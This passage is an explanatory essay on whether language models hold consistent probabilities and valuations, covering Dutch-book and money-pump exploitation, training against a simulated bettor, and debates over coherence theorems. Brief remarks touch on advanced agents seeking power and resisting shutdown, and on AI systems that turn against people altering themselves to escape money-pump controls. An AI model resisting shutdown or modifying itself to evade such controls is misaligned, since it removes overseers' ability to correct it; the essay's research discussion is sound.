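The same counting works for values. Suppose the first author would pay 70 dollars for the fishing permit and the second would pay 50. A good predictor of their texts gives "70" a probability of 0.7 and "50" a probability of 0.3 after a formal opening, and the reverse after a casual one. If it draws its answers at random from these probabilities, its average price is 64 dollars in the formal style and 56 in the casual style. If it always gives the most likely answer, its prices are 70 and 50, the same as the permit agent's.

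The model is easier to defend here than in the bridge example. If a customer asks what *she* would pay for a permit, her style may be evidence of her tastes, so a model that answers 70 to one customer and 50 to another may be right about both. This defence fails if the model is buying permits for one company, because the company's need for them doesn't depend on who typed the question.

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, describes another way for inconsistency to arise, which doesn't require any change of style. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a model's probabilities for its next words reflect three opinions about how likely they are:

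| Opinion | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each opinion obeys the laws of probability. The model's most likely answer is 30% for A and 40% for B, but only 30% for "A or B", because the second and third opinions agree on that figure and together outweigh the first. If the model bets at these prices, it will buy 100-dollar bets on A and B for 30 and 40 dollars and sell one on "A or B" for 30. The payouts cancel, so it loses 40 dollars. A person unsure which opinion to trust would avoid this by averaging them, which gives 21%, 25% and 46%.

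Goldstein shows that rankings can produce the same problem. A model that mixes several rankings may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. If the model always chooses the more likely answer, these majorities become a fixed cycle.

Goldstein's argument gives a reason to expect inconsistency across conversations, most clearly in models that answer at once, but it does not show that no next-word predictor can have consistent preferences, as Goldstein concludes. The argument assumes that the model remains unsure which number to write. Goldstein defends this by saying that training discourages extreme probabilities and that the training text is varied. Yet a model that reasons before it answers could work out the average and then be almost certain to write "21%". *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) cites an experiment by Tak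 and colleagues in which models that did more reasoning obeyed the axioms of expected utility much more closely. Goldstein also accepts that nothing prevents a model from being consistent within one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy tried to remove the inconsistency by adding a simulated bettor to the training. The bettor bets on a claim and its denial, and on the same claim in two question formats. If the model gives a claim probability p and its denial probability p′, the bettor's best guaranteed profit is |p + p′ − 1|/2. If the model gives the claim probabilities p₁ and p₂ in the two formats, that profit is |p₁ − p₂|/2. The model's penalty rises with these profits, so training moves it towards probabilities that leave the bettor no guaranteed profit.

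In the first experiment, Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer factual questions while keeping the bettor's profits low. The median profit from bets on a claim and its denial fell from 0.237 to 0.003 on questions the model had not seen in training. But two of the four runs failed. In one kind of failure, the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5, which made its answers consistent but uninformative. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. On questions that required combining two comparisons, the model did no better than chance in these runs.

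Answering 0.5 to everything works only because the bettor is limited to pairs. Suppose he could also bet on four ranges of a stock's return, exactly one of which must occur. He could sell the model a bet on each range that pays 0.25 if the return falls in it. At a probability of 0.5, the model would pay 0.125 for each bet, so he would collect 0.5, pay out 0.25, and keep 0.25. Training against a limited bettor therefore teaches a model to be safe from the bets he can make, but not necessarily from others.

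The next experiment added a penalty of (p − t)² for claims known to be true or false, where t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. This gives the model a reason to be right as well as consistent. A later experiment kept this penalty and left out the bettor, to find out which of them was responsible for the improvement. The table gives the median profit from a claim and its denial and the average profit from two formats, over ten runs for each kind of training:

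| Training | Claim and denial | Two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and the truth penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, the truth penalty and the bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The truth penalty accounted for some of the improvement on denials, since a model that correctly rates a claim as true should also rate its denial as false. It did not reduce the difference between formats, which fell only when the bettor was present. The full training did not reduce accuracy. The model answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% after training on facts alone. Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability. The result also held for a second family of models, where the profit from two formats fell by half.

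Training was less reliable at 7 billion parameters, and one of four runs ended with close to chance accuracy on factual questions. More worryingly, even before training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 to almost everything, so part of what had looked like consistency was overconfidence. No bettor can use logic alone to take money from someone who is certain that every mountain in a list is taller than the next, even if the true order is the reverse. Andrews and Sarkar give a similar warning about their own measure, since a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

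In another experiment, a small neural network replaced the bettor. It had to divide its budget between four pairs of claims it could exploit and four it couldn't, without being told which were which. By the end of training, it put 75% of its money on the exploitable pairs. Learning to find these pairs matters because nobody can list in advance all the ways to ask one question.

These experiments used short claims built from a few templates, and Dragonevskiy did not test free conversation. All the trained models were small. The penalties applied only to probabilities, so the experiments don't show whether the method would work on prices or preferences.

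### Penalties without a bettor, and repairs after the fact

Andrews proposes a broader set of penalties, including one for preferences, but does not test them in training. The penalties rest on theorems showing that choices fit at least one set of beliefs and utilities exactly when they satisfy certain conditions. We can therefore compute each penalty from the model's answers without knowing the correct answers. The penalty for inconsistent credences is the guaranteed profit that Andrews and Sarkar measured.

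For preferences, Andrews uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about shopping on a budget. Suppose apples cost 2 dollars and pears 1, and a model with 9 dollars buys four apples and one pear. Then the prices swap, and with another 9 dollars it buys one apple and four pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for 6 dollars, so its choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other. The contradiction disappears if we count a basket as affordable only when it costs less than two thirds of the budget, and the penalty is the remaining third. A model whose choices fit a single utility function has a penalty of zero.

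Andrews recommends giving the model the same problem in several wordings and penalising inconsistent answers, which is what the permit agent would need. But each set of questions should keep the model in one role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles ought to agree. This is sensible, but a model could then pass every test and still value a permit at 70 dollars as an angler and 50 as an accountant. If it spends the same company's money in both roles, a trader could still profit from the difference.

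Training for accuracy may also reduce inconsistency as a side effect. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that it also became harder to exploit. This makes sense for credences, because accurate forecasts of related events have to be nearly consistent. Such training helps less with values, because usually no later event shows whether a valuation was right.

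In "Dutch books and money pumps: Rectifying vulnerabilities in LLMs through rationality" (2025), Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper show, according to Andrews, that a trader can directly exploit language models' inconsistent probabilities and cyclic preferences. They propose correcting the answers after the model has produced them, without changing the model.

Dragonevskiy tried a repair of this kind, replacing a model's probabilities with the nearest consistent ones. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for claims and their denials, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for claims in two formats. This fall is compatible with Predd and colleagues' theorem that a suitable correction improves inconsistent credences whatever the truth is, because the theorem concerns squared error, not accuracy. Suppose a claim is true, and a model gives it 0.6 in one format and 0.1 in the other. Replacing both with 0.35 lowers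 the total squared error from 0.97 to 0.845. But if we count any probability above 0.5 as a "yes", the model goes from one right answer out of two to none.

Prompt instructions are no substitute for either approach. When Andrews and Sarkar told a model to count how many past returns fell in each range and start from those proportions, its forecasts became much less consistent. The forecasts became more consistent when Andrews and Sarkar gave the model the counts.

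### The argument that capable agents will become consistent

So far, researchers have supplied the pressure towards consistency, but some writers on AI think that capable agents will come under such pressure anyway. In "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence" (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent whose choices don't fit a utility function has vulnerabilities that waste its resources, and that a system able to redesign itself would have a reason to remove them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" argues that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if it isn't visibly defeating its own purposes. An agent would be visibly defeating its purposes if, for example, it paid a cent to have a switch flipped and another cent to have it flipped back.

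The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out and criticises this reasoning in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The first premise is that, according to supposed theorems, an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than another in some way the agent cares about and better in none. The second premise is that advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies, and the conclusion is that they will maximise expected utility. People who accept this argument often care about it because they also think such agents will seek power and resist being shut down.

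Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, suppose the permit agent that buys for 69 dollars and sells for 51 assigns a utility of 1 to the complete history in which it does exactly this, and 0 to every other history. It then maximises its utility by losing 18 dollars. This is Broome's problem of emptiness again. Saying that an agent maximises utility lets us predict its behaviour only if we limit what the utility can depend on, for instance to how much money and how many permits the agent ends up with. We then need a separate reason to think that the agent cares about those things and not about the path it took.

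Thornley objects that the theorems don't exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but dominated strategies don't appear in their theorem or in Savage's. The Dutch-book theorems concern sure losses, but they restrict credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem shows that undominated rules for acting on observations maximise expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

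*Completeness* means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley's example of a preference gap is someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it might well not. Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument against such gaps, but his money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, the others fail for agents with preference gaps.

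A money pump might fail against an agent that has no preference between its permit and any sum from 50 to 70 dollars. The agent could exchange the permit for 55 dollars and then buy it back for 56, which would leave it a dollar poorer. Thornley suggests that the agent follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. When it takes the 55 dollars, it turns down keeping the permit for free, so it then refuses to buy the permit back at a loss of a dollar. Refusing isn't against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the permit to 56 dollars.

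Unlike most forms of resolute choice, this policy never requires such an agent to act against a preference, provided that its preferences are transitive and it can foresee its own choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The policy could make it act against a preference only if it prefers B to C and the policy forbids B because A is better. By transitivity, the agent then also prefers A to C. Both options left after turning down A are therefore worse than A, so an agent with foresight would have taken A at the start.

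Gustafsson would answer that an agent with gaps may rationally abandon the policy, since it doesn't prefer to keep to it. That may be right about rationality, but Thornley is asking what advanced agents will do. If an agent keeps to the policy and loses nothing, exploitation gives it no reason to acquire complete preferences. The philosopher Adam Bales likewise argues in "Will AI avoid exploitation?" that an agent can avoid exploitation without acting as if it maximised expected utility.

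### What exploitation would do to the permit agent

A reader of Thornley's essay replied with a small theorem about an agent that has a fixed price for moving from any possible world to any other. If no series of moves that ends where it began has a positive total price, the agent's preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepts the theorem but notes that it only rules out cycles, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximises expected utility.

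The theorem also assumes that the agent's prices don't change, which leaves out the permit agent. We can adapt it. Let b(c) be the most an agent will pay for the permit in context c, and s(c) the least it will accept for it. A trader who sells the permit in one context and buys it back in another makes at most b(c) − s(c′). To be safe, the agent needs

b(c) ≤ s(c′) for every pair of contexts c and c′.

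If the agent buys and sells at one fair price in each context, this condition has to hold in both directions, so the prices must all be equal. If its buying and selling prices can differ, its highest buying price across contexts only has to be no more than its lowest selling price. For example, an agent that never pays more than 50 dollars or accepts less than 70 is as safe as one that always buys and sells at 60.

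Exploitation therefore gives the permit agent a reason to change, but doesn't determine how it changes. The agent can settle on a single price, stop trading wherever its valuations conflict, or keep records and refuse to buy a permit back at a loss. Whether it ends up with a single valuation depends on which of these is least burdensome for it, not just on how much a trader profits.

### Whether present systems face the pressure

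Exploitation makes an agent consistent only if someone can control the context in which the agent chooses and repeatedly profit from its inconsistency. The losses must also lead to changes in the agent.

Language models meet the second and third conditions better than people do. Anyone can question a model as often as the operator permits, and Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 forecasts for their study. Since every copy has the same parameters, a wording that raises the price in one conversation will probably raise it in others. The user also writes most of the prompt, so a trader can choose wording that moves the price in their favor. A company can prevent some of this by putting every request into a fixed form before the model sees it.

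The first condition holds only when a model's answers commit someone's money, and in most tests of inconsistency they did not. A model that buys and sells for a company is a real target, although competition between traders would reduce what each could take.

The last condition is the weakest. A model's parameters normally stay the same while people use it, so it can lose on the same trade a thousand times without changing. The company or customer that bears the loss may notice it and train the next version differently, but a round trip that costs 18 dollars is hard to spot among thousands of legitimate trades at changing prices. Meanwhile, the first stage of training continues to reward different answers in different styles.

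All four conditions hold for Dragonevskiy's bettor, who profits from the model in every round, chooses the format, and changes the model's parameters directly. Even then, some inconsistency remained outside the wordings he used. In the second family of models, the median profit from a claim and its denial was almost zero with the trained wording of the denial and 0.005 with a new one. The figure for a model trained without the bettor was 0.126, so most of the improvement carried over to the new wording.

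Self-correction doesn't need a trader, but it may make a model consistent only within each conversation. A model that can see its earlier price may stick to it, so a conversation that began with the first list settles on 70 dollars and one that began with the second settles on 50. A trader can still buy in the second conversation and sell in the first.

Goldstein sees some benefit in this. If AI systems ever turned against people, we might drain their resources with money pumps, even if the systems knew they were exploitable. But the plan works only while the last condition fails, because a system that could read its own records or alter itself could stop the losses. Goldstein concedes that a model may become consistent over a long conversation and suggests that shorter conversations may be safer.

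### What consistency leaves open

An agent is safe from the round trip if it always values the permit at the same amount, whether that is 60 dollars, a cent or a million dollars. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and aims. Dragonevskiy likewise notes that no one can use logical bets to exploit a consistent believer in a flat earth. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had disturbing goals. In later tests, Ajayi and colleagues still found substantial inconsistency, so it remains uncertain how consistent these models' values are.

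Consistency would make an agent's values easier to discover, because its choices in one context would be evidence of what it would choose in another. It would also make the agent better at getting whatever it wants.

The demand for consistency also doesn't determine which value the agent will settle on, because the penalty |p₁ − p₂|/2 is zero whenever the two answers match. If we required the model that learned from the two authors to give one probability in both styles, the probability that best predicted their texts would be 0.5, because each wrote half of them. If the first author had written three times as much as the second, it would be 0.75. For the bridge, we can correct the probability by checking when the builders finished it. For the permit, there may be nothing to check, and the single price would depend on which author had written more unless someone chose a different price.
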